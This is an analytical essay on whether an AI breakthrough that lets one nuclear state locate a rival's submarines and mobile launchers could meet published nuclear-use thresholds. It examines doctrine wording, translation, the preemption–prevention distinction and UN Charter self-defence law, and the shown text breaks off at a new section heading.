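# Whether a rival's capability breakthrough, without any attack, can meet a declared nuclear threshold

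## The question and the terms it needs

Every nuclear-armed state except Israel, which does not acknowledge having nuclear weapons, has said something publicly about when it might use them. The statements appear in posture reviews, laws, decrees and leaders' speeches, and many make nuclear use conditional on something an enemy does, such as launching a nuclear attack. A declared threshold is a condition of this kind that a government has stated publicly. The question is whether a rival can meet such a condition without attacking anyone, simply by becoming able to do something new. A capability breakthrough is a sudden gain of that sort, with no use of force yet. Some strategists now worry about a breakthrough in artificial intelligence that could strip a nuclear power of its ability to retaliate.

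Suppose A and B are nuclear-armed states. A keeps some of its missiles on submarines and others on trucks that move around its roads, so that an enemy cannot find and destroy them. A's intelligence service learns that an AI system in B can probably locate all of the submarines and trucks. B has not attacked, moved forces or made a threat, and A knows of no date on which B plans to act. Does A's published doctrine allow it to respond with nuclear weapons?

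### Deterrence and the second strike

Deterrence means dissuading an adversary from an act by making it look too damaging to the adversary or too unlikely to succeed. Between nuclear powers, it depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a first strike. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace explained the logic in a March 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that runs a podcast on global risks. Lalwani said that striking first would be suicidal as long as each side could still do unacceptable damage in reply.

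The size of an arsenal therefore matters less than how much of it would survive an attack, and states protect their weapons in different ways. The United States spreads its weapons over silos, submarines and bombers. Britain relies on submarines alone. Russia and China put part of their forces on road-mobile launchers, which the United States has avoided because the public would not have accepted nuclear missiles being driven around its cities.

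An opponent can try to take this ability away with a disarming strike, an attack meant to destroy a rival's nuclear forces before they can be used. Such a strike need not use nuclear weapons. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, considers a scheme in which miniature drones block missile launchers with small explosions, but doubts that it would catch everything. The opponent can also attempt decapitation, which means killing a state's leaders, or cutting them off from their nuclear forces, so that no order to retaliate arrives. Decapitation targets nuclear command and control, meaning the people, sensors and communications a government relies on to order the use of its nuclear weapons. Missile defence helps with either kind of attack, because an attacker that can shoot down a few surviving missiles does not have to destroy every one on the ground.

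B's AI matters to the disarming strike because B can now probably find A's submarines and mobile launchers, which depend on hiding for their safety, unlike silos, whose locations are known. But one submarine can hold as many as 200 warheads, Winter-Levy points out, so an attacker that misses a single submarine has gained very little. Suppose A has a hundred submarines and launchers on patrol, and B's system has a 99 per cent chance of locating each one correctly, with independent errors. The chance that it locates all hundred correctly is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent. If errors tend to occur together, that chance is higher, but B also misses more missiles when the system fails.

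A still has reason for alarm long before B fires anything. Winter-Levy notes that the American economy is about fifteen times the size of Russia's, but Washington cannot dictate to Moscow on matters Russia cares about enough, because Russia can always raise the risk of nuclear war. A state that loses its second strike loses that means of limiting what others can demand of it. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that a power able to disarm its rivals would have enormous leverage even if it never used a nuclear weapon. The extreme case is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one state to impose its will on all others, including nuclear-armed ones.

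If A did respond with nuclear weapons, that would be first use, which means using nuclear weapons before the opponent has used them. Here A and B are not at war and B has not attacked, unlike in the familiar case of first use, where a country is losing a conventional war.

### Public words and secret plans

A state's declaratory policy is what it says publicly about nuclear use. Its war plans are separate, and hardly anyone outside government sees them.

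The United States discloses more about how it plans for nuclear use than most nuclear-armed states. Its public Nuclear Posture Review of 2022 says that the country would consider using nuclear weapons only in extreme circumstances, to defend its own vital interests and those of its allies and partners. The President separately issues classified employment guidance, which the Defense Department turns into military instructions and plans. These provide the options that a President could choose from in a crisis. Congress requires a public account of the guidance, which the Department of Defense's *Report on the Nuclear Employment Strategy of the United States* (2024) gives in five pages. President Biden reportedly approved the classified guidance in April 2024, according to Mount and Kristensen (2024) in *Biden Nuclear Weapons Employment Guidance Leaves Nuclear Decisions to Trump*.

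The Defense Department describes the guidance as consistent with the posture review. It also discloses requirements that can't be deduced from the words "extreme circumstances". One is to keep counterforce capabilities, meaning weapons that can reduce an adversary's ability to use its own nuclear forces. A long-standing American requirement called damage limitation goes further. According to the Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026), it calls for enough nuclear forces to destroy most, if not all, of an adversary's nuclear weapons before they can launch. The association argues that the requirement should be dropped because it gives Russia and China a reason to launch sooner in a crisis. B's position in the opening case therefore has a partial precedent. For decades the United States has planned for roughly the kind of strike that B's AI would make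 easier, and its rivals have faced that threat.

Plans can also change while the public wording stays the same. In August 2026 Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, and Admiral Richard Correll, the head of US Strategic Command, previewed a review that will recommend more options for limited nuclear use, which probably means more types of short-range, lower-yield weapons. Both confirmed that declaratory policy would not change. The Arms Control Association's *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* (2026) observes that they gave little indication of whether the new weapons would be for starting a nuclear exchange or responding to one.

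Later declassification does not fully close the gap either. The National Security Archive (2020), which publishes declassified government records, compiled 27 documents on the American nuclear posture from the Truman years into the 1980s, and cautioned that some highly important material was still secret. Anyone asking whether B's breakthrough meets A's declared threshold has to work from the published text, because an option in a war plan, even a leaked one, is evidence of what A has prepared for and not a condition that A has announced.

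### From a laboratory result to an attack

A breakthrough turns into an attack by steps, and a given piece of doctrinal wording may apply at one step and not at an earlier one. Five stages are enough to sort the cases:

1. **A laboratory result.** Researchers in B show that the AI can find A's submarines and launchers, perhaps only in recorded data. No military unit relies on it.
2. **A military option built from it.** B's planners connect the AI's output to particular weapons and write a plan that they could put before B's leaders.
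3. **The option deployed.** The sensors, communication links and weapons are in the field, the crews have trained with them, and B could carry out the plan on order.
4. **Preparations to use it.** B does things that make sense mainly if it means to strike soon, such as raising the alert level of the assigned missiles or moving its leaders into shelters.
5. **An attack under way.** B has launched its missiles, or has begun to disable the networks that carry A's launch orders.

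In the opening case, B's AI can do something remarkable in the laboratory, but B has written no plan that relies on it and assigned it no weapons.

It is less clear whether A could be confident of this. A new missile needs factories and test flights, which satellites can photograph. Location data can go straight to B's existing forces over a link that no satellite will show, so a result of this kind might become a military option faster than a new weapon would. However, Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that militaries gain an advantage from a technology more often by working it into their training, doctrine and routines than by inventing it, and that they absorb new things slowly. A disarming strike has to reach every target at nearly the same moment, which leaves very little room for error with an unfamiliar tool. For a strike on a whole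 arsenal, slow absorption probably matters more than the speed of passing on data. This would reassure A less if B had been rehearsing an ordinary version of the same strike for years.

The boundaries between the stages are partly a matter of judgement. Delaney notes that a nuclear strike is a discrete event, whereas an AI lead has no definite point at which it becomes dangerous, because the danger depends on the gap between the rivals, which can widen gradually.

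A limited version of the opening case has already happened. Between the 1960s and the 1980s, the US Navy was at times rather good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters, such as the gap between Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom, to reach the open ocean. Winter-Levy cites this as an example of how windows of vulnerability open. On the scale above, the capability was deployed, since the navy was using it at sea. It was more limited than B's because the Soviet Union also kept missiles on land.

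### Why AI raises the question now

Strategists disagree about whether AI could ever produce the opening case. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe something very close to it, with a "transparent ocean" in which submarines can no longer hide and AIs that pinpoint mobile launchers. They propose that states deter such AI projects by threatening to sabotage them. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) opposes any race to artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what human minds can), partly because AI-based intelligence work could make warheads, missiles and submarines much easier to find. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, makes the boldest claim. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes him as writing that the military advantage "would be decisive even against nuclear deterrents". Pimpale makes the more modest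 claim that by the mid-2030s AI could make satellites, interceptors and missiles so cheap to design and build that the leading state could afford a disarming strike that has so far cost too much.

Lalwani and Winter-Levy disagree. They expect finding every submarine and launcher to remain extremely hard, though they allow that a very fast jump in AI could change that, and they doubt that a President would trust an AI's conclusion that it had found them all. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) also think it far from clear that a decisive strategic advantage is possible.

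Their main point, though, is that believing in the danger may be enough to cause a war. If a rival sees American AI as a severe enough threat, it may be tempted to strike preventively, because it expects the United States to become more dangerous later, even though no American attack is imminent. The rival would not know whether such an advantage is possible, whether the United States is on course to get it, or whether Washington would use it to threaten the rival's survival. State A knows more than this rival would about its opponent's capability, but it knows nothing about B's intentions.

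The expiry of New START makes matters worse. The treaty limited American and Russian strategic forces until February 2026, and no agreement has replaced it.

### Four questions that are easy to confuse

Somebody who asks whether A would "go nuclear" over B's breakthrough may be asking any of four things.

One question is whether B's breakthrough meets any of the conditions for nuclear use in A's published doctrine, read carefully and at face value. The answer could be yes even if A's leaders would never act on it, because a doctrine can permit nuclear use without committing the government to it.

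Meeting a declared threshold does not make nuclear use legal, because a state cannot expand its legal rights by publishing a doctrine. The legal argument depends largely on whether an attack has happened or is imminent. Other rules govern how a state may fight once a war has begun, and the American guidance requires all nuclear plans to comply with them. The declared threshold could therefore be met while an American President still has no lawful plan to carry out.

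What A could rationally do is a further question. B still has its own arsenal, so a nuclear strike on B would very likely bring on at once the destruction that A fears, which might otherwise never have come. A also has less desperate options. Pimpale mentions building more silos, submarines and launchers, raising the alert level, disrupting the rival's AI work, and negotiating a treaty. But if A is convinced that it will soon have no deterrent left, waiting is risky too. How much weight that risk deserves depends on how sure A can be about an AI system it has never seen.

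What A's leaders would actually do is a matter of prediction. Patell and Guest suggest that governments facing a threat to their sovereignty could come to see the risk of nuclear war as worth taking. A state might reach that view even if its doctrine rules out nuclear use in such a case, or reject it even if its doctrine does not. Delaney lists ways China might respond to an American lead in AI, from cyberattacks on data centres to nuclear detonations high above the United States, and expects the last to be far less likely than the first.

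## How to read a clause on nuclear use

Before asking whether B's AI meets A's declared nuclear threshold, an analyst has to pick out the sentences in A's doctrine that set one, because most sentences in a nuclear doctrine do not permit anything. The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Fundamentals of State Policy of the Russian Federation on Nuclear Deterrence* (2024), the official English version of Russia's current doctrine, makes the launch of ballistic missiles at Russia a condition for using nuclear weapons. It also mentions anti-satellite weapons, which worry Moscow, but nothing in it allows a nuclear response to them alone.

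### Six questions, in order

1. Does the sentence authorise nuclear use, or does it only describe the world? Authorising sentences contain a verb of permission. Russia "reserves the right to employ" nuclear weapons. Britain "would consider using" them, in the wording reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Declared Nuclear Policies by NPT NWSs* (2026), a collection of texts from the five nuclear-weapon states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises. The analyst can set aside a sentence that authorises nothing, which is why this question comes first.

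2. What event sets it off? It might be a missile launch, an invasion, or a decision by A's leaders that an attack is coming. Some sentences name only a state of affairs, such as a danger to vital interests. The analyst then has to ask what could bring that danger about, and whether a result in a foreign laboratory could do it.

3. Must an adversary have acted, and with what means? Russia allows for nuclear use after aggression with conventional weapons that creates "a critical threat" to its sovereignty or territorial integrity. That takes an act, a type of weapon and a result, and all three have to be present. B's AI might well create a critical threat to A, but B has committed no aggression, so a clause like this would not apply.

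4. What standard of evidence does it name? Russia requires "reliable data" that missiles are on their way. North Korea's 2022 nuclear law covers an attack "judged to be on the horizon", according to the Arms Control Association's *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law*, and a judgement can rest on much less than radar tracks. The looser the standard, the easier it is to stretch a clause to cover a capability that nobody has yet seen in use.

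5. Who decides? In Russia it is the President and in Britain the Prime Minister. The French President also has sole responsibility for assessing what France's vital interests are, so the person who decides whether to use the weapons also decides where the threshold lies. No outsider can work out the French answer from the text.

6. Does another sentence widen or narrow it? Russia treats aggression by a non-nuclear state as a joint attack if a nuclear state supports it. This widens the circle of possible targets, though somebody must still have committed aggression. Britain's phrase is "extreme circumstances of self-defence", and "self-defence" narrows it considerably.

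### Five kinds of wording

An attack clause applies only once an attack has happened or the state has detected one under way. Russia's condition about "reliable data on the launch of ballistic missiles", for example, requires that missiles have been launched, but not that they have landed. On the scale from a laboratory result to an attack, such a clause applies only at the last stage.

North Korea's "on the horizon" is an imminent-attack clause, which applies when a state judges that an attack is about to happen. It can apply before an attack begins, while the rival is preparing to strike. A frightened enough leader might stretch it to cover a weapon that is deployed and ready. But the clause still requires a judgement that an attack is coming, and a capability does not by itself show that.

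A threat clause permits nuclear use in response to a danger to survival, sovereignty or vital interests, without plainly requiring an attack. One example is the American wording about "extreme circumstances" to defend vital interests. "Defend" implies a threat of some kind, but the phrase doesn't require an attack. This is the only kind of clause permitting nuclear use that B's breakthrough could plausibly meet before B prepares to strike. A would have a stronger case that the clause was met once B had deployed a military option than when B had only a promising result.

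A danger list sets out developments that deterrence is meant to counter, but does not itself authorise nuclear use. This kind of wording is the easiest to mistake for a threshold, because its items look like the breakthroughs that people worry about. Russia's list, for example, includes an adversary's "strike systems in space". But the first item on that list is a potential adversary's possession of nuclear weapons that it could use against Russia. If the list authorised nuclear use, the United States would meet the condition just by having a nuclear arsenal.

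In a review clause, a state reserves the right to change its nuclear promises if technology changes. Britain promises not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear states that keep to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it may review that promise if "emerging technologies that could have a comparable impact" to weapons of mass destruction make it necessary. An AI breakthrough might qualify. But the clause would only let Britain change the promise, which is not the same as using a weapon, and the promise never covered nuclear-armed states like B.

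### How summaries move the threshold

The Russian doctrine sets out dangers and conditions for nuclear use in similar lettered lists a page or so apart, and a one-sentence summary can easily confuse the two. It might say, for example, that Russia could use nuclear weapons over missile defences or weapons in space. This would be wrong, because the doctrine lists these as dangers and not as conditions for nuclear use.

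Summaries can also misstate the conditions. The Heritage Foundation (2023), an American think tank, gave "an imminent attack on Russia" as the first condition in Russia's previous doctrine, from 2020. The doctrine actually required reliable information that ballistic missiles had been launched. The summary also described another condition as "a threat, such as a cyberattack" on Russia's command systems, where the English text of the time had "attack by an adversary". Both changes make it easier to read the doctrine as covering a rival that has not yet attacked.

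Under Russia's 2020 doctrine, conventional aggression could justify nuclear use only when "the very existence of the state is threatened". The phrase "sovereignty and territorial integrity" appeared elsewhere, among the general aims of nuclear deterrence. In October 2022, when Russia was losing ground in Ukraine, Vladimir Putin said the doctrine provided for nuclear use to protect sovereignty and territorial integrity. Minic (2025), in *Russia’s Nuclear Deterrence Put to the Test by the War in Ukraine*, interprets this and similar remarks as attempts to compensate for a threshold that everyone knew to be very high. A leader's speech counts as declaratory policy when it announces a new condition, but Putin claimed to be describing the existing doctrine, and its text shows that his description was inaccurate. Two years later, the government moved the phrase into the threshold itself.

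### Danger, threat and two kinds of strike

Russian military doctrine distinguishes between *opasnost*, a danger, and *ugroza*, a threat. The 2010 doctrine, available in English from the PIR Center (2022), a Russian research institute, defines a military danger as a set of factors that could lead to a military threat under certain conditions. It defines a military threat as a real possibility that a conflict will break out, together with a high degree of readiness by some party to use force. By these definitions, B's laboratory result would be a danger, but it would not become a military threat until B also looked ready to use force.

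English translations differ on the first word. The PIR Center's text uses "danger", but RSI's *Russian Military Doctrine Primer* (2022) uses "risk" in an almost identical definition from the 2014 doctrine, as does the Foreign Ministry's translation of the 2024 nuclear doctrine. Someone reading only the English could take "dangers" and "risks" for separate categories. Treating either word as a synonym for "threat" is a worse mistake, because it removes the step that depends on the rival's readiness.

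The other troublesome pair is *uprezhdayushchiy*, usually "preemptive", and *preventivnyy*, "preventive". In English strategic writing the difference is large, because only preemption responds to an attack that seems imminent. Russian officials do not reliably make this distinction. In 2009 Nikolai Patrushev, then secretary of Russia's Security Council, told the newspaper *Izvestia* that a new military doctrine would allow for an *uprezhdayushchiy* (*preventivnyy*) nuclear strike on an aggressor in critical situations. The second adjective appears in brackets, as if it explained the first. The word "aggressor" adds to the ambiguity, since it suggests that the other side has already attacked or is about to.

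English reports also use "pre-emptive" and "preventive" interchangeably. TASS's *Russia may borrow US idea of disarming strike*, an account of remarks Putin made in December 2022, refers to a US "pre-emptive strike theory" near the top and a "theory of a preventive strike" at the end, and he appears to mean the same thing by both. Analysts also use "preemptive" for steps that involve no strike. *Russian Military Strategy* (Kofman, Fink and colleagues, 2021) describes a Russian concept of active defence that includes "preemptive measures to anticipate and prevent conflict". The adjective is therefore a weaker guide to a clause's meaning than whether the wording requires an attack to be imminent.

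### One text in two translations

Four passages in the 2024 doctrine show how much a clause's meaning can depend on the translator. The official English version of each appears below beside an informal one from the Russia Maritime Studies Institute's *Fundamentals of the State Policy of the Russian Federation* (2024). Two translators at the US Naval War College produced the informal version within a week of the decree.

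| Russian | Russian Foreign Ministry | Russia Maritime Studies Institute |
|---|---|---|
| *voyennyye opasnosti* | military risks | military dangers |
| *primenit* (nuclear weapons) | employ | deploy |
| *kriticheskaya ugroza*, which occurs twice | critical threat, both times | critical threat, then grave threat |
| *vozdeystviye* (on command infrastructure) | actions by an adversary affecting | a strike by an adversary on |

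"Deploy" is a translation error that could seriously mislead a reader, because deploying a weapon normally means putting it in the field, and the Russian verb here means to use it. The problem with "grave" is harder to notice. The Russian text uses the same adjective for the required threat in two consecutive paragraphs, but the American version translates it as "critical" in the first and "grave" in the second. A careful reader might build an argument on that difference.

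The last row matters most for AI. It concerns state or military infrastructure whose loss would disrupt Russia's nuclear response, and *vozdeystviye* broadly means acting on something or having an effect on it. Malware that disabled a launch network would clearly "affect" the infrastructure, but whether it would be "a strike" is debatable. SCEEUS's *The Ladder of Nuclear Escalation* quotes the 2020 version in English as "attack by an adversary". Translation is probably why the clause looks much wider in the official English of 2024, since Minic compares the two doctrines in detail and reports no change to this condition.

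In either translation, the clause covers only something an adversary does to the infrastructure, so a breakthrough that stays in B's laboratory falls outside it. The choice of word begins to matter when B uses its AI to get inside A's command networks, especially if B only observes and damages nothing.

### When the text does not mention the case

Russia's list of dangers includes hypersonic weapons, combat drones and directed-energy weapons, but artificial intelligence appears in neither the list nor the conditions for nuclear use. An omission like this can mean that the state has excluded the case or chosen to leave it open. The state's own statements about how vague its policy is are often the best guide to which it intended.

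China's policy leaves the least room for interpretation. China promises not to use nuclear weapons first "at any time and under any circumstances", which covers an AI breakthrough without mentioning AI. Britain, at the other end, calls itself "deliberately ambiguous about precisely when, how, and at what scale" it would contemplate nuclear use. President Macron said much the same of France's red lines in March 2026: "Our red lines are not clear. They cannot be." An analyst can infer almost nothing from the absence of an AI breakthrough in British or French policy, because neither country has tried to list its thresholds.

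Russia falls somewhere in between. Its doctrine makes uncertainty a principle of deterrence, but only about the "scale, time, and place" of nuclear use. It lists the conditions for use one by one, so the more natural reading is that a case missing from the list falls outside the threshold. This inference isn't conclusive, because the word "only" does not appear before the list.

The history of a text can also help. After Patrushev's interview, many expected the new military doctrine to provide for preemptive nuclear strikes. It appeared in February 2010 without them, and Charnysh reported that it contradicted what Patrushev had said. A senior general's remarks then led some observers to expect a preventive nuclear strike in the next version, the 2014 doctrine, but the Carnegie Endowment (2015) found no such provision in the published text. When officials have discussed an idea in public and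 the final document omits it, the omission looks deliberate. However, the decision may have been only about what to publish, and the idea could survive in a classified plan.

### What close reading cannot settle

Governments write nuclear doctrines partly to frighten people. Russia's doctrine states that nuclear deterrence should make a potential adversary realise that retaliation is inevitable. The timing of its publication was probably meant to send a message too. According to Minic, Moscow had the 2024 text ready and released it two days after Washington allowed Ukraine to fire long-range American missiles into Russia. A government that wants to frighten others has a reason to choose wording that covers more situations than it expects to act on.

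A clause on nuclear use may be vague because leaders do not know what they would do or disagree with each other, as Perkovich (2026) points out in *How to Assess Nuclear ‘Threats’ in the Twenty-First Century*. In that case, the clause has no hidden meaning for an analyst to recover. Leaders may also be vague deliberately, to keep their options open or to avoid a commitment that would embarrass them if they failed to carry it out. They are addressing allies and their own voters as well as the enemy, and a phrase that reassures one audience may alarm another.

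Reading too much into menacing words can make real warnings easier to miss. Perkovich cites a count by Voice of America, the US government's broadcaster, of 135 Russian "nuclear threats" between February 2022 and December 2024. He thinks most were frightening allusions or symbolic gestures, with no change in the readiness of nuclear forces. At least once, though, in the autumn of 2022, there was evidence that Russian commanders were preparing for possible nuclear use, and people who had heard many empty threats might have missed it. Fiona Cunningham and Ven Bruusgaard (2026), in *The Risks of Getting Russian and Chinese Nuclear Strategy Wrong*, likewise warn that it is dangerous to misjudge when major powers would use nuclear weapons first.

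No outsider can enforce a state's nuclear doctrine, so a rival could not invoke the text to stop that state from using nuclear weapons in a case the doctrine does not cover. Russia's doctrine binds the government bodies involved in nuclear deterrence, but the President approved it by executive order, the state may adjust it as circumstances change, and the President decides whether to use nuclear weapons.

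## Telling preemption from prevention

Preemption means striking first in the belief that an enemy attack is imminent or beginning, as when State A believes State B is about to launch missiles. Prevention means striking first in the expectation that a rival will become more dangerous later, though no attack is imminent, as when A believes B will be too strong to resist in two years. An imminent-attack clause covers only preemption, but a leader might stretch a threat clause to cover prevention. Some doctrines also use legal language, such as Britain's "extreme circumstances of self-defence", and lawyers disagree about when self-defence can begin.

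### What soldiers and strategists mean

The US Defense Department has defined a preventive war as one that a state starts in the belief that conflict is inevitable but not imminent, and that delay would be riskier. Because the definition depends on what the attacker believes, a war can be preventive even if the attacker has entirely misjudged its rival.

Gray (2007), in *The Implications of Preemptive and Preventive War Doctrines*, distinguishes preemption from prevention by who decides on war. In preemption, the enemy has already decided, and the victim can only choose whether to strike before the attack arrives or after it. In prevention, which Gray calls shooting on suspicion, the attacker decides on war and chooses when to start it, though it could have waited or negotiated instead. He adds a further category, precautionary war, for an attack launched without real evidence of hostile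 intent or dangerous capability, in case either appears.

His standard for preemption requires incontrovertible evidence that the enemy has ordered or begun an attack. His Cold War examples are plans to launch missiles once sensors had shown that the other side's were on the way. By this usage, Russia's condition about "reliable data" on a missile launch permits preemption, even though it is an attack clause. Other writers would call a launch under that condition retaliation, so it helps to check what an analyst means by "preemption" before relying on the term.

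RAND's *Striking First* (2006), a study for the US Air Force, distinguishes preemption from prevention by motive. A preemptive attacker wants to strike first rather than second, while a preventive attacker wants to fight sooner rather than later, often because the rival is about to acquire a powerful new capability. The study's standard example of preemption is Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967, and its example of prevention is Israel's 1981 bombing of Osirak, an Iraqi nuclear reactor. It calls both "anticipatory attack" and treats them as the ends of a continuum. Such an attack is more tempting the more certain a state is that the enemy will otherwise attack, and the more it would gain by striking first.

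B's breakthrough gives A a reason to act early, because A's missiles are worth more today than they will be once B can find them. But it is only weak evidence that B will attack. Even a large military advantage may not lead a state to strike first, since anticipatory attacks hurt the attacker politically. In October 1973 Israel decided against a preemptive attack on Egypt for that reason, according to RAND.

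An attack by A on B would be preemption if B's own attack were under way or its preparations showed that one was coming. It would be prevention if B had only a deployed option, a written plan or a laboratory result, and precaution if A had heard only rumours. The boundary between deployment and preparation may be very hard to see. B keeps some of its missiles ready to fire every day, so a strike guided by AI might need almost no visible preparation. A could then have only the minutes after B launches in which to preempt.

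### What the UN Charter allows

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter prohibits the threat or use of force against other states. There are two exceptions. The Security Council can authorise force, and Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". A state that relies on Article 51 must report its actions to the Council immediately. Read literally, Article 51 gives A no right to use force of any kind until B's attack has begun.

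Many lawyers accept a somewhat wider right, which they trace to the burning of the *Caroline* in 1837. A force from British-ruled Canada crossed the Niagara River and burned the American steamboat, which was carrying men and arms to Canadian rebels. Daniel Webster, the US Secretary of State, later said that Britain would have to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation", a standard that became known as the *Caroline* test. *The Merits of the Case* divides it into necessity, imminence and proportionality, the last of which ruled out anything "unreasonable or excessive". Scholars still disagree about whether the raid met the test. B's laboratory result clearly would not justify force under it, because A has time to deliberate and several other means to try.

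In 2004 a United Nations high-level panel considered whether a state may act alone against a threat that is real but not imminent. The panel accepted that a state may act against an imminent attack if nothing else would deflect it and the response is proportionate. Its example of a non-imminent threat was a state acquiring the capability to make nuclear weapons, allegedly with hostile intent, which is quite close to B's position. The panel held that the worried state should then take its evidence to the Security Council, which can authorise preventive force. If the Council refuses, there is still time for negotiation, deterrence and containment, because the threat is not imminent. The panel thought that letting states decide alone posed too great a risk to global order, since allowing one state to act this way would allow all of them to.

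The panel's advice is of little help between nuclear powers. If B is a permanent member of the Security Council, it can veto any resolution against itself. The panel also recommends deterrence while there is still time, but A expects to lose its ability to deter B.

At the opposite extreme, Gray considers preventive action "legal, or legal enough", because the Charter recognises an inherent right of self-defence whose limits are a matter of interpretation. He admits that, on this view, the law does not constrain a state's decision to go to war at all. This counts heavily against the view, because Article 2(4) is meant to constrain that decision.

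### Nuclear weapons and a state's survival

The Charter mentions no particular weapon. The UN General Assembly therefore asked the International Court of Justice (1996) whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. The court's advisory opinion does not bind states but carries considerable weight. The judges found unanimously that no rule specifically authorises nuclear weapons, and by eleven votes to three that no rule bans them completely. They also held unanimously that nuclear use is unlawful if it violates Article 2(4) and fails to meet the requirements of Article 51. Even in self-defence, it must comply with humanitarian law, the rules that protect civilians and limit suffering in war.

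The judges split seven to seven on the hardest point, and the President of the Court used his casting vote. In the resulting paragraph, the Court held that nuclear use would "generally be contrary" to the law of armed conflict, but said it could not conclude definitively whether such use would be lawful or unlawful in "an extreme circumstance of self-defence" in which a state's survival was at stake. The seven judges who voted against the paragraph did not all object for the same reason. Three of them had also rejected the finding that there is no complete ban on nuclear weapons, so they can hardly have thought the paragraph too strict.

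In this paragraph, the Court declined to answer a question about self-defence, which does not amount to permission. A government in A's position might still read it as permission, and the former Russian president Dmitry Medvedev has invoked the opinion. But the Court did not relax the conditions under which self-defence begins, or rule on whether a state may act before an attack. It is also doubtful whether A's survival is "at stake" when B becomes able to destroy A's deterrent, because B might do nothing even with A at its mercy.

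The opinion also applies directly to declared thresholds. The judges held that declaring a readiness to use force is an illegal threat if using that force would be illegal. So if preventive nuclear use is unlawful, a doctrine that openly reserved the right to it would violate the Charter even if no weapon were ever used. This gives governments a reason to keep such wording vague or to phrase it as self-defence.

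The same reasoning protects B. Some states had argued that merely possessing nuclear weapons is an unlawful threat. The Court did not accept this as a general rule, because whether possession is an unlawful threat depends on how the state envisages using the weapons. So it would be odd to treat merely possessing an AI that makes existing weapons more effective as a threat of force.

### The last window of opportunity

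There is a case for letting A act earlier because, if it must wait until an attack is imminent, it may have to wait until it can no longer defend itself. Suppose that B's system works and that B has connected it to missiles on constant alert. A's first sign of an attack might be the launch itself, perhaps half an hour before most of A's forces are gone. In a passage Gray quotes, Elihu Root, a former US Secretary of State, claimed in 1914 that every state has a right to act before it becomes "too late to protect itself".

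Michael Schmitt, a legal scholar, turned a similar thought into a test in 2003 and applied it to Iran in Articles of War's *Israel’s Operation Rising Lion and the Right of Self-Defense* (2025). Under this "last window of opportunity" test, a state may use force before an attack if it can show three things:

1. The adversary has the capability to attack.
2. The adversary has irrevocably committed itself to attacking.
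3. The state must act now or lose the chance to defend itself effectively, and peaceful means have failed or would probably fail.

If any of these is missing, Schmitt considers the action preventive, and it is unlawful unless the Security Council has authorised it. The test does not depend on the date of the expected attack. Articles of War's *Assessing the Legality of Israel’s Action Against Iran Under International Law* defends a similar reading for terrorism and weapons of mass destruction, where waiting for an attack to materialise could be catastrophic.

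A's best argument is that its window for effective defence may close once B can reliably destroy its retaliatory force. A state that relies on conventional defence, by contrast, can miss one opportunity and still fight later.

B's capability and A's opportunity to stop it may never coincide. A might be able to stop B while B is still turning its laboratory result into a military plan, but B does not yet have the capability at that stage. Once B fields the system, it has the capability, but A may no longer be able to stop it. Schmitt faced this problem with Iran, which had no nuclear weapon in June 2025. He answered that capability could include the likely acquisition of a weapon in the near term, especially if the adversary could soon put it out of reach underground. AI fits that description well, because B could copy a trained model to several sites very quickly.

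A would find it much harder to show that B is committed to attacking. Schmitt inferred Iran's intent from decades of statements by its leaders calling for Israel's destruction. He argued that the side making such threats should bear the risk that others take them seriously, and that a state facing an existential danger deserves more leeway. But B has threatened nobody, so A could only argue that B would not have built a disarming capability unless it meant to use it. This is a poor inference, because such a capability is also useful for bargaining, coercion, and limiting the damage in a war that someone else starts.

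In 1981, the US government rejected the argument that a state's military capability alone justifies attacking it, when it joined a unanimous Security Council resolution condemning the Osirak raid. Just Security's *An Unserious Justification for an Unnecessary War* (2026) recalls that Washington argued that "the military capacity to injure or even to destroy another State" was not a sufficient basis for defensive force. This seems plainly right between nuclear powers. B has probably been able to destroy A's cities for decades, and if capability were enough, each would have had the right to attack the other all that time.

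Opinio Juris' *The “Last Window of Opportunity” Test Is Not the Law* (2025) objects to the test as a whole. It counts at most four states that have endorsed the idea (the United States, Britain, Australia and probably Israel), against the 120 members of the Non-Aligned Movement, who have repeatedly insisted that nobody should rewrite or reinterpret Article 51. The count of opponents is a little generous, since the movement's 2019 statement does not mention the last-window test by name. Joining a collective statement also commits a state to little. The 2019 statement opposed doctrines of pre-emptive attack, including with nuclear weapons, yet three years later North Korea, a member of the movement, passed a law providing for nuclear use against an attack it judged to be coming. Still, four supporters are far too few to establish a rule of customary law against opposition on that scale.

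The same article points out how easily the test can be relaxed. When Schmitt rejected Russia's justification for invading Ukraine in 2022, he listed an actual capability to attack among the essential elements of a lawful case. Three years later a probable future capability was enough. Opinio Juris asks whether "near-term" means a week, a month or a year. The question is even harder for AI, because A may be unable to tell whether B's system is a month or five years from being reliable.

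The table shows when A could lawfully use some force, though not necessarily nuclear force, under each reading of the law.

| What B has done | Military term for A's strike | Article 51 read literally | Imminent-attack reading | Last-window test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory result | Prevention or precaution | No | No | No |
| Written a military option | Prevention | No | No | Only if near-term capability counts and B is committed to attacking |
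| Deployed the option | Prevention | No | No | Only if B is committed to attacking |
| Prepared to use it | Preemption | No | Yes, if an attack is clearly coming and nothing else would stop it | Yes, if B is committed and nothing else would work |
| Begun an attack | Preemption in Gray's sense, or defence | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### How governments have used the word "imminent"

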